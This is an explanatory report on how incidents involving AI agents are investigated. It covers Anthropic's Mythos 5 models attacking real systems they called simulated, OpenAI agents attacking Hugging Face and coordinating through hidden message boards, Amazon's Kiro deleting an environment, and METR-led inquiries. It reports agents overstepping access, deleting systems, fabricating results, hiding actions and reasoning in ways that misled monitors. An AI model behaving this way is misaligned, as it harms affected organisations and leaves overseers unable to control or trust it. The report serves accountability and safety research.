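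The research model's decision to stop is less reassuring than it first appeared. When Anthropic replayed the run from the moment the model recognised a real company, the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would take about 130 actions for it to be more likely than not to have stopped. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

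Anthropic got much better results when it changed the instructions to let the research model end the task without penalty if a fault in the environment had made the task impossible. When the replay started at the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, the model gave up within four turns every time. When the replay started later, while the model was reasoning about whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time. A working way to end the task would probably have prevented this incident even with the internet connection open.

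Resampling has its own weaknesses. Anthropic kept the earlier part of each run, so the model may have continued harmful behaviour partly because that behaviour was already in the transcript. In the longer replays, another Claude model generated the tool outputs. Language models also graded most of the results, and Anthropic couldn't check every grade by hand. It has more confidence in comparisons between conditions, such as the fall from 69% to 23%, than in any single percentage.

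### Reading internal activity

Anthropic's researchers also looked for differences between what the models wrote and what was happening inside them. A model processes text as large sets of numbers called activations. One of their tools translates activations into short descriptions in ordinary language, and another measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word.

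Mythos 5 called its environment simulated in 234 actions. In 44 of these (19%), the translation tool's output described something as real, although the nearby text did not. The other tool detected activations linked to words such as "probably" and "perhaps" somewhat more often where the model called the environment simulated (11.6% of positions) than elsewhere (8.2%). The model may therefore have had doubts that it did not write down.

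The evidence is weak, because the translation tool can produce made-up details. Some of its descriptions may also reflect only the text the model was writing, rather than why it acted. For example, the tool sometimes described Mythos 5's answers as "building a justification for continuing" when the model was writing an argument that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own.

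Anthropic says it trusts the model's reasoning and its answers to questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That ranking is doubtful for finding causes, because the answers changed with the timing and wording of the question, and the reasoning misled a monitor. Resampling at least shows whether changing a particular piece of evidence changes what the model does, though none of the methods can establish what the model believed.

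### How Anthropic's explanation changed

Anthropic's explanation changed substantially in about six weeks. On 30 July, it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the scaffold and test setup). It argued that the models had attacked real systems because they believed, "arguably reasonably", that those systems were simulated. It also took some comfort in its most recent model having stopped by itself.

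On 31 August, Anthropic described a failure of operational security and two problems in the models' behaviour. The models had interpreted evidence in a way that let them carry on, and they had been willing to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic called these problems biased reasoning and recklessness, and described both as misalignment, meaning behaviour the models' developer did not want.

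In the September report, Anthropic also withdrew its earlier claims about belief, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was what Claude had said. It had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and relied on the reasoning traces before it ran the experiments. But it did not claim that Mythos 5 knew it was attacking real systems. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief.

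The open connection is still part of the explanation, since the same models would have done no damage outside the test if it had been closed. But a different model might have done less damage even with the connection open. Anthropic replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan and let several models choose the next move. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of samples, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. One move in a run that another model began is limited evidence, but it suggests that the choice of model mattered. As in the constructed case with two necessary mistakes, an investigator who tested only one cause could easily give it all the blame.

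Misalignment can also result from human decisions. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included exercises in respecting boundaries, such as impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. The other version's training omitted these exercises and penalised unnecessary questions to the user. This second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, so Anthropic chose it for release.

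Anthropic now says that removing the exercises was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually poor behaviour. In a later experiment, it continued training a partly trained Mythos 5 with a broader set of such exercises than the one it had removed. That version averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, while the released model averaged about 4.1. Because the set was broader, the experiment does not measure the effect of the original decision. Anthropic has not found a single root cause for the bias.

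## How an agent's action is traced to human decisions

Anthropic did not find a single root cause, and investigators of plane crashes and factory accidents rarely do either. They usually find several contributing causes, many of them decisions that people made long before the final error. Investigators can adapt the same methods to incidents in which an AI agent took the final action.

### Methods from accident investigation

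Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann published the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) in 2000 to classify the causes of aviation accidents. It has four levels. An investigator starts with the pilot's mistake and asks at each further level what made it possible.

| Level | What it covers in aviation | The bicycle shop's deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The pilot's errors and rule violations | The agent deletes 412 records after checking ten |
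| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Fatigue, poor communication, bad weather | The request does not define a test record |
| Unsafe supervision | Supervisors who plan badly or leave known problems alone | The approval step is off, and the person watching the alerts dismisses a warning |
| Organisational influences | Staffing, budgets, procedures, company culture | Management opens the live database to agents without having anyone check their permissions |

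Here the agent takes the pilot's place, so the human decisions begin at the level of preconditions. HFACS is useful for looking beyond the pilot, but sorting faults into levels doesn't show how they are connected. The original levels also cover only one organisation, whereas outside firms supplied the shop's model and hosted its database.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, treats accidents as failures of control. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she describes a system as a set of controllers, human or automatic, that must each keep a process within safe limits. A controller needs the power to act, feedback about what is happening and an accurate picture of the process. After an accident, the investigator maps these controllers, up to the managers and regulators, and asks what each was supposed to control, what information it had and why its decision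 made sense at the time.

Suppose the shop's manager believed that the agent had to ask before deleting anything, but the contractor had left the approval step off and the manager received no report showing this. Under Leveson's approach, investigators would need to explain the manager's false belief as much as the agent's guess about email addresses. A monthly test of the approval step would correct that belief, whereas telling everyone to be more careful would not.

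Ezell and colleagues draw on this tradition to divide the causes of AI agent incidents into three classes:

- **System factors** are the same in every run. They include the training data, the learning methods, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffold.
- **Contextual factors** depend on the task and its setting, such as a vague request, excessive access to tools or a web page with malicious instructions.
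- **Cognitive errors** are observable flaws in how the agent notices, understands, decides or acts. The term does not imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

Cognitive errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the system and its context. In one example from the paper, a malicious web page gets an agent to send private data to a stranger. The developer could filter the agent's inputs better, and the deployer could block the page. The classes are useful because they point to different people who could have acted.

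However, none of the classes identifies a person. "Excessive access to tools" sounds like a circumstance, but in the shop's case an engineer had granted that access. An investigator has to trace each factor to a decision by asking who chose it.

### Four questions about each decision

An investigator can then ask four questions about every decision:

1. Who made it?
2. What did they know, or could they easily have found out?
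3. What else could they have done?
4. Would that have prevented the harm or made it less likely or less severe?

If the answer to the last question is yes, the decision was a contributing cause. Blame depends more on what the person knew and what else they could have done. At the shop, the engineer's and the analyst's decisions both contributed, but the engineer's is harder to excuse. The engineer knew that the old account could delete any customer and could have set up one with narrower permissions in a day. The analyst could have defined a test record, but she may not have known that the agent could delete anything without asking.

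Hindsight makes it hard to judge what people knew. After the deletion, the Friday warning looks obvious. An investigator should find out how many similar warnings that month were false before deciding how a reasonable person would have interpreted it.

Investigators also struggle to establish what would have happened if someone had chosen differently. Researchers can re-run an agent from a chosen step, but they cannot replay an engineer's decision, so investigators rely on simulations, similar cases and judgement. Testing one decision at a time can also clear everyone, even when their decisions mattered. Suppose the agent could read a file containing a second powerful credential. Narrowing the agent's own credential might not have saved the records, because the agent could have found the second one, as the PocketOS agent did. Removing only the file would not have saved them either. The investigator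 has to test both changes together to see that both decisions mattered.

### Where to stop

Every decision depends on earlier ones. An engineer may have been short of time because management had not replaced a colleague, and management may have been saving money because sales had fallen. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen observed that investigators tend to stop when they reach a familiar cause with a known remedy. A company that usually retrains staff after incidents will therefore tend to identify poor training as the cause.

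A more defensible rule is to keep tracing back as long as a different decision would plausibly have changed the outcome and somebody could decide differently next time. Under this rule, the shop's investigation would include the unfilled job but not the fall in sales, because the fall is too loosely linked to the deletion and nobody at the shop chose it.

Investigators sometimes have to stop earlier because they have no further evidence. In OpenAI's case, the public record ends with on-call staff who let a test continue, and nobody has published their reasons. A report should say when the evidence is incomplete. Otherwise, readers may assume that the problem started with the last people mentioned.

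### The seconds before the Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group. A safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The car's software was acting under human supervision, though it was not the kind of AI agent that runs commands and edits files. The public record of what happened is unusually complete.

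Most of that record is in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency.

| Seconds before impact | The car's software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and labels her a vehicle | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Still looking down |
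| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle, and soon predicts that she will travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her "other" and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back the brakes | Looks up about one second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
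| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

Whenever the software reclassified Herzberg, it did not use her earlier positions, so it never identified that she was crossing the road. The car hit her at 39 mph, and Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

Uber had restricted the car's braking in several ways. When the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second to avoid braking violently for false alarms, and it did not alert the driver when that second began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could prevent a collision, not to make one less severe. Uber also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever its software was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands.

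Volvo later simulated the crash with its own braking system switched on, varying how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 of 20 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo has an interest in this result, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. But a British research centre tested the same model on a closed track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

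Vasquez had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, and had done so 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. A television programme was streaming to her account throughout the trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log recorded no interaction. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond.

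### The decisions behind the crash

Until autumn 2017, Uber's test cars carried two people, one to watch the road and one to take notes about the software's behaviour. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, because a new tablet had made note-taking easier. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed the recordings of Vasquez. She had driven the route in autonomous mode 73 times and received a performance award at the end of 2017.

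| Decision | What the decision-makers knew | What else they could have done | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vasquez looked away from the road | Watching the road was her job, and Uber banned phone use | Watch the road | Very likely |
| Uber switched off Volvo's braking | The two systems interfered with each other | Change its radar frequency and work with Volvo on the brakes, as it did after the crash | Very likely, according to the simulation and track test |
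| Uber's software did not treat crossing outside a crosswalk as a pedestrian's likely goal | Its drivers often met such pedestrians, and it trained them with dummies | Include that goal, as later software did | Very likely, though Uber changed several things at once |
| Uber removed the second person | Watching the road and taking notes were now one person's job | Keep two people | Probably, but nobody can measure it |
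| Uber rarely checked the videos | It had caught drivers using phones | Check a sample from every driver | Possibly |
| Arizona required no safety plan for tests with a driver in the car | California already required a permit | Review plans before allowing tests | Unclear |

Uber's use of dummies in driver training is strong evidence against the company. Uber expected people to cross outside crosswalks and prepared its drivers for this, but not its software. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the point of the original impact.

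Uber also caught 18 drivers breaking the phone ban between April 2017 and February 2018. Its stated penalty was dismissal, but it retrained nine of them and let them stay. The NTSB does not say how many of these cases came before Uber removed the second person, so they are clearer evidence against the decision to keep checking so few videos than against the decision to remove that person.

The further back a decision is from the crash, the harder it is to judge what a different choice would have changed. If Uber had applied to the state, someone might have asked how it kept its drivers alert. But Uber could have pointed to three weeks of training and a camera in every car, and that might have satisfied an official. The NTSB notes that no comprehensive study has measured whether state rules for testing self-driving cars work. It is therefore reasonable to trace the crash back no further than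 Arizona.

It's also unclear which official made Arizona's decision. The NTSB criticises the state's transportation department, but the governor's 2015 order on self-driving cars did not instruct the department to require applications. An investigator would need to ask whether the department could have required them without that instruction.

### The Board's causes and the prosecution

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because her phone distracted her. It listed several contributing factors:

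- Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture
- Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs
- Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing

The Board called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, but this explanation is only partly convincing. She placed a phone in the centre console before she left the garage, which suggests a choice more than a gradual loss of attention. Complacency may still explain why the choice felt safe after 73 trips.

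The criminal case was much narrower. According to a letter from Polk (2019), the attorney for another county, local prosecutors passed the charging decision to her office because they had previously worked with Uber. She found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. Her office did not explain further, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. The letter came eight months before the NTSB published its findings about Uber's safety culture.

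Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Billeaud, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). Her lawyers said she had been reading work messages on a company phone while the programme played on another phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame because it had left her without a second employee. The prosecutor answered that watching the road was her "one job and one job only".

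A criminal court needs proof against a particular defendant, while the Board's task is to prevent the next crash, so the difference between the Board's list and the prosecution does not prove injustice. But because Vasquez pleaded guilty and prosecutors had cleared Uber, no criminal trial examined the company's decisions. Someone who followed only the criminal case could easily conclude that the crash had one human cause.

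### The Kiro dispute

In December 2025, a fault interrupted a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Nobody outside the company has published an investigation, so the public has only a press account and Amazon's reply.

Four people familiar with the event told the Financial Times, for *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes to the system, and that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also said that the company gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required.

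Amazon called the event "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that the failure affected only AWS Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon had also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that AI's involvement was a coincidence.

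The accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest, because Amazon's statement does not deny that Kiro made the change. A misconfigured role explains why the deletion was possible, but not why Kiro chose to delete the environment. At the bicycle shop, the broad credential and the agent's guess both contributed to the loss, and the same could be true here.

Amazon argues that any tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. That may be true of the permissions, but the missing approval weakens the argument. If an engineer would have needed a colleague's approval to make the change by hand and Kiro did not, the colleague could have caught the mistake only when an engineer made it. After the incident, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, which suggests that it also saw a weakness there.

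A few records would settle most of the dispute:

| Question | Record that would answer it | What the answer would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the deletion? | The transcript, including the engineer's request | If the engineer asked for it, "user error" is a fair description. If Kiro proposed it, the agent's choice also contributed. |
| Did anyone approve it? | The approval log, the text on the screen and the session's settings | Either a person accepted the deletion, or the request for approval was off or did not work |
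| Why was the role so broad? | Its change history and the roles of other Kiro users | A one-off mistake points to whoever set up the role. A general policy points to managers. |
| Was Kiro's involvement a coincidence? | Replays from the same point, and records of how engineers handled similar faults | If Kiro often deletes the environment and engineers rarely do, it was not |

Amazon probably has much of this evidence, since the Financial Times reports that it wrote an internal review. But the wording of such a review can change before anyone acts on it. Fortune (2026) describes a document about a later series of outages that originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor. According to CNBC, somebody removed the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it. The edit might have corrected a mistake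 or hidden an embarrassing finding. To tell which, an investigator would need the earlier drafts and the reasons for the change.

The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving an older Amazon assistant. Amazon first told the newspaper that "both instances" were user error and that the second had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. It later called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". These statements could both be true if the fault was in an internal system outside AWS, but Amazon did not say that it was.

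On the published evidence, Amazon is right that access control contributed, but the company has not shown that the agent's involvement was a coincidence. The Financial Times' account of Kiro's choice is plausible but depends on anonymous sources.

### Whether machines can leave nobody responsible

Some philosophers doubt that such a trace will always lead to a responsible person. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argues that people can be responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it has learned, so neither its makers nor its operators can fully predict it. He concludes that blaming them for some of the harm it causes would be unjust. Society must then, he argues, either accept a gap in responsibility or give up such machines, and he considers giving them up unrealistic.

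Responsibility does not require as much foresight as the argument implies. Nobody at Uber could have predicted the exact order in which the software would relabel Herzberg, but the company knew that people crossed outside crosswalks and that unfinished software makes mistakes. That knowledge was enough to justify stronger safeguards. Releasing a machine whose behaviour is hard to predict is also a decision. What people could easily have found out matters too, because if ignorance were always an excuse, a company could reduce its responsibility by never watching its own videos.

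Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) argues that no such gap exists, because our ways of holding one another responsible are flexible enough for new technology. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci's *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) instead distinguishes several gaps, since deserving blame is different from owing the public an explanation or having a duty to prevent harm. This second view fits the Kiro case well, because Amazon could owe its customers a full account even if no individual there deserves blame.

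Matthias's argument is most convincing the first time a machine does something new. Few people at OpenAI could have expected an agent to leave notes for other agents on a package server. After a team saw the message board in late May, at least the people who knew about it could no longer say they had no reason to expect this.

### When the nearest human takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a human in an automated system can take too much of the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it. She compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the passengers.

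Vasquez's case only partly fits Elish's argument. Prosecutors charged no one else, even though Uber had removed the colleague beside her and disabled the Volvo's emergency braking. But Vasquez did have control, and blaming her was reasonable, because a driver who was watching the road could probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

An engineer who approves a misleading prompt after fifty harmless ones would be a clearer case. Amazon's engineer might be another. If company policy gave Kiro all of its users' permissions, calling the incident "user error" blames the engineer for a management decision. The term is fair if the engineer broke the rules by widening the role's permissions.

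People can also use computers as scapegoats, as Helen Nissenbaum warned in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). Jer Crane came close to this when he used his agent's "confession", since he had created the powerful token and left it where the agent could read it.

### Many hands and blameless review

When many people contribute to a decision, it can be hard to say who is responsible for the result, even after a fair investigation. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands in a 1980 article about public officials. He wanted to judge individuals by what they contributed and what they knew, rather than automatically blaming the person at the top or blaming the group as a whole.

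Uber's decisions show why this is difficult. The one-second delay reduced false alarms, switching off the Volvo's brakes avoided interference, and the tablet made the second person's job easier. Each choice had a sensible reason, but together they left one distracted driver as the main protection in an emergency. Someone needed to assess their combined effect, but Uber's division had no dedicated safety manager, and the head of operations did that job while also running the tests. The decision to leave it that way also belongs in the trace. But the NTSB mostly attributes the decisions to the division as a whole, so outsiders cannot judge individual managers as Thompson proposed.

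Many software companies deliberately avoid judging individuals. In a blameless review, staff describe what happened without fear of punishment, and the reviewers assume that everyone acted sensibly on the information they had. The main argument for this is that an engineer who expects to lose their job for reusing an account has a strong reason to hide it, and the company then doesn't learn why accounts with narrower permissions take a day to set up.

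Critics object that such a review protects the executive who cut the staff or set the deadline, as well as the engineer who made the mistake. Leaders also often commission the review and can decide how far back it goes and what the public sees.

The Tempe case suggests that an investigation does not shield leaders merely by declining to assign blame. The NTSB does not assign fault, and US law keeps its reports out of civil lawsuits for damages. Yet it criticised Uber's safety culture and a state government, while the criminal process, which was meant to assign blame, held only the driver responsible. The NTSB could make these criticisms because it was independent of Uber and chose its own scope. An internal review has neither advantage, however open the staff are.

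A company can reduce the problem by identifying decisions by role, including those of senior managers, and handling deliberate misconduct separately. The Financial Times reported that Amazon managers wanted 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and closely tracked whether they did. A blameless review of the Kiro incident could examine who set that target, and whether they had checked what permissions the agents would have, without faulting the engineer.

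## Who investigates, and with what access

An internal review at Amazon could establish who set the target for AI use, but outsiders would learn only what Amazon chose to publish. Most incidents involving AI agents raise the same problem. The company that ran the agent usually has the transcripts and the model, and employs the people whose decisions an investigator wants to examine. A victim may have its own records, as Hugging Face did, but those records could not show what OpenAI's staff had known. An outside investigator therefore depends on the company for most of the evidence, including any evidence against it.

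### The terms of the inquiry at OpenAI

OpenAI agreed to an outside inquiry on 29 July 2026, eight days after disclosing that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research started work at OpenAI's offices that evening. They planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for a total of six days. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, although OpenAI gave them free credits, which they used to analyse the transcripts with GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack.

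The agreement limited the inquiry to seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the ExploitGym tests had contributed to the behaviour. OpenAI also set the date range, 26 June to 13 July, although nearly all the data came from 7 July or later.

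The inquiry did not cover whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how their training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies. The investigators could therefore explain much about the agents' choices but little about OpenAI's. The on-call staff's advice of 27 June to let the test run continue fell within the agreed period, but none of the seven questions covered it.

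The investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, so they had no way to resample its decisions as Anthropic did with its own models. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either.

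OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the inquiry's scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They say that, apart from the redactions they point out, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

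### Whether the inquiry was independent

According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI objected that, as far as they knew, the only people to examine the incident did so "at OpenAI's discretion and with its consent".

A letter from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, makes a similar complaint, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms and allowed data from only one week. The agreed period was longer, but nearly all the data did come from one week. The letter also cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, where agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had communicated for weeks. An inquiry confined to the Hugging Face attack had no mandate to investigate such a discovery.

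Wijk and colleagues say they knew their work might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI could therefore influence the report without redacting anything. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been different.

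Money is probably a smaller concern than access. METR relies on donations, and its *Updates* page reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. It can operate without OpenAI's fees, but it would still need permission to investigate the next incident.

Limited access was still probably better than none. The investigators pointed out in their drafts that OpenAI's first selection of transcripts had gaps, and OpenAI supplied a much fuller set for the third visit. They also published a different conclusion from OpenAI's about the agents' main motive. Without the investigators, the public would have had only OpenAI's explanation.

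The investigators' findings about the agents can fairly be called independent, though their choice of questions cannot. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their scope, so their work should not count as confirmation of OpenAI's account of what its staff did.

### Anthropic's agreement with METR

Anthropic announced in September that METR would investigate the four incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The terms are much wider than OpenAI's. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can agree to extend it. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

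With eight weeks, investigators can read more of the evidence themselves. They also have less to read, since the Anthropic incidents involved seven runs, compared with about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI. Transcripts from outside the incidents could show whether the same behaviour occurred in tests where it did no damage. Anthropic also published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, so other researchers can check its interpretation of that run without needing an access agreement.

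The inquiry was useful even before it began, because preparing for it led Anthropic to the fourth incident.

METR does not appear to have published its findings. On 23 November its updates page listed no report on these incidents, and on 5 December its home page featured none. If the eight weeks began when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in early November. METR may have extended its work, or the two organisations may still be checking the text for confidential material.

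Even a generous agreement cannot require Anthropic's contractor, Irregular, to hand over its messages or let METR interview its staff, so METR may hear only Anthropic's side of its misunderstanding with Irregular about internet access.

### Who decides what the public sees

The right to publish matters as much as access, and METR's terms with Anthropic changed during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under the older terms, which let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, though Anthropic did neither.

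Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. This arrangement covers risk assessments in general and is separate from the incident inquiry. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that Anthropic can still require the team to redact certain sensitive findings.

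Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had a right to redact, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the information could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them.

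That right places little burden on a company and shows readers where to be cautious, but they still can't check the reasoning. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that safety standards cannot develop if people have to rely on judgements they can't examine. Cotra, who was one of the three investigators at OpenAI, notes that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. It is therefore hard for readers to evaluate an expert's verdict without seeing the evidence behind it.

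Secrecy is harder to justify when investigators ask who made a decision. A competitor could learn something from details of how OpenAI trained its research model, but hardly anything from knowing which role approved the restart on 7 July. An agreement could allow redactions only for specified kinds of secret, such as training methods and security weaknesses, and not for facts that are merely embarrassing.

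### What air accident investigators can require

Arnold and Llerena propose a federal body to investigate serious AI incidents, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the Tempe crash. The NTSB does not need an airline's permission to investigate an accident. It can interview employees, hire outside experts and issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to produce documents or testify. Aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records.

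Aviation also protects people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976, the US space agency NASA has run a confidential reporting system for pilots and others in aviation. NASA removes names from the reports, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

A contract between a company and an investigator could reproduce some of these features:

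| Feature | How US aviation secures it | What a contract could do for AI incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Preserved evidence | Operators must keep wreckage and records | Require the company to keep transcripts and models, if it signs before the incident |
| Evidence from unwilling people and firms | The Board can issue subpoenas | Nothing, because it binds only those who sign |
| Control of the questions | The Board sets its own scope | Let the investigator choose the questions and the dates |
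| Publication | The Board publishes its findings | Rule out a veto and limit redactions |
| Separation from blame | Law keeps the Board's reports out of civil suits for damages | Stop the company from using the findings to discipline staff, but not stop a court or a victim from using them |
| Protected reporting | The regulator waives some penalties | Protect staff from their employer, but not from regulators |

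Companies may sign contracts with investigators too late, but they could easily fix this. OpenAI and METR agreed on terms 16 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, and by then OpenAI had already decided which records to copy. An agreement signed in advance could specify what to preserve and let the investigators start immediately.

The evidence from an AI incident includes the model itself. OpenAI's encrypted research model may still exist, but nobody can test it until OpenAI makes it available. A law on preserving evidence would need to require keeping a working copy of the model in an isolated environment, along with the scaffold and settings from the incident.

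Separating an investigation from blame depends most on legislation. An engineer at OpenAI might be willing to explain the advice of 27 June to an investigator who only wants to prevent the next incident, but much less willing if a lawyer could later use the explanation in court. A promise from OpenAI or METR would not remove that risk.

The NTSB's approach would need some adaptation, because it is slow compared with AI development. The Board published its findings on the Tempe crash 20 months afterward, and a developer could replace a model several times in that period. But it had issued a preliminary report two months or so after the crash with the basic facts, and an investigator of AI incidents could do the same.

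### METR's proposal for investigating the worst cases

METR published its own proposal on 28 July, the day before its agreement with OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

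Investigators could use the log to find out how common the behaviour is. METR had already documented 44 incidents in a May report on Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In these incidents, agents had broken out of test environments, given themselves extra permissions, fabricated results or hidden what they had done. An investigator who sees only the incident that reached the news can't tell whether it was isolated or the worst of many similar ones.

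Investigators would first establish what happened, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

METR says a full investigation requires the ability to run the models involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and automated searches of the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, researchers would also run ablations, removing part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests that investigators could release basic facts sooner by conducting a narrower inquiry, like the one at OpenAI.

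The proposal has two weaknesses. A company that logs carefully will appear to have more incidents than one that does not look for them, so companies have a reason to log as little as possible unless everyone follows the same rules. Companies also cannot log what they fail to notice, as OpenAI at first failed to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

The questions also concentrate on the model's motives and training. These matter, but the answers might not reveal who knew about the message board in May or why nobody stopped the tests. Interviews with staff could cover this if the investigators' mandate included managers' and responders' decisions as well as the agents' behaviour.

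### How companies and Congress have responded

AI companies have responded mainly with voluntary commitments. Anthropic says it and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Anthropic is also working with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and is in early discussions with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

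The first proposals in Congress were for audits. On 23 July, Reuters (2026) reported that six members of the House of Representatives from both parties had proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models. The Department of Commerce would accredit the auditors. In a letter of 9 September, Senator Richard Blumenthal also called for mandatory independent audits, under a bill of his own. Audits could find weak safeguards before an incident, but an auditor needs different powers to investigate an incident after it happens.

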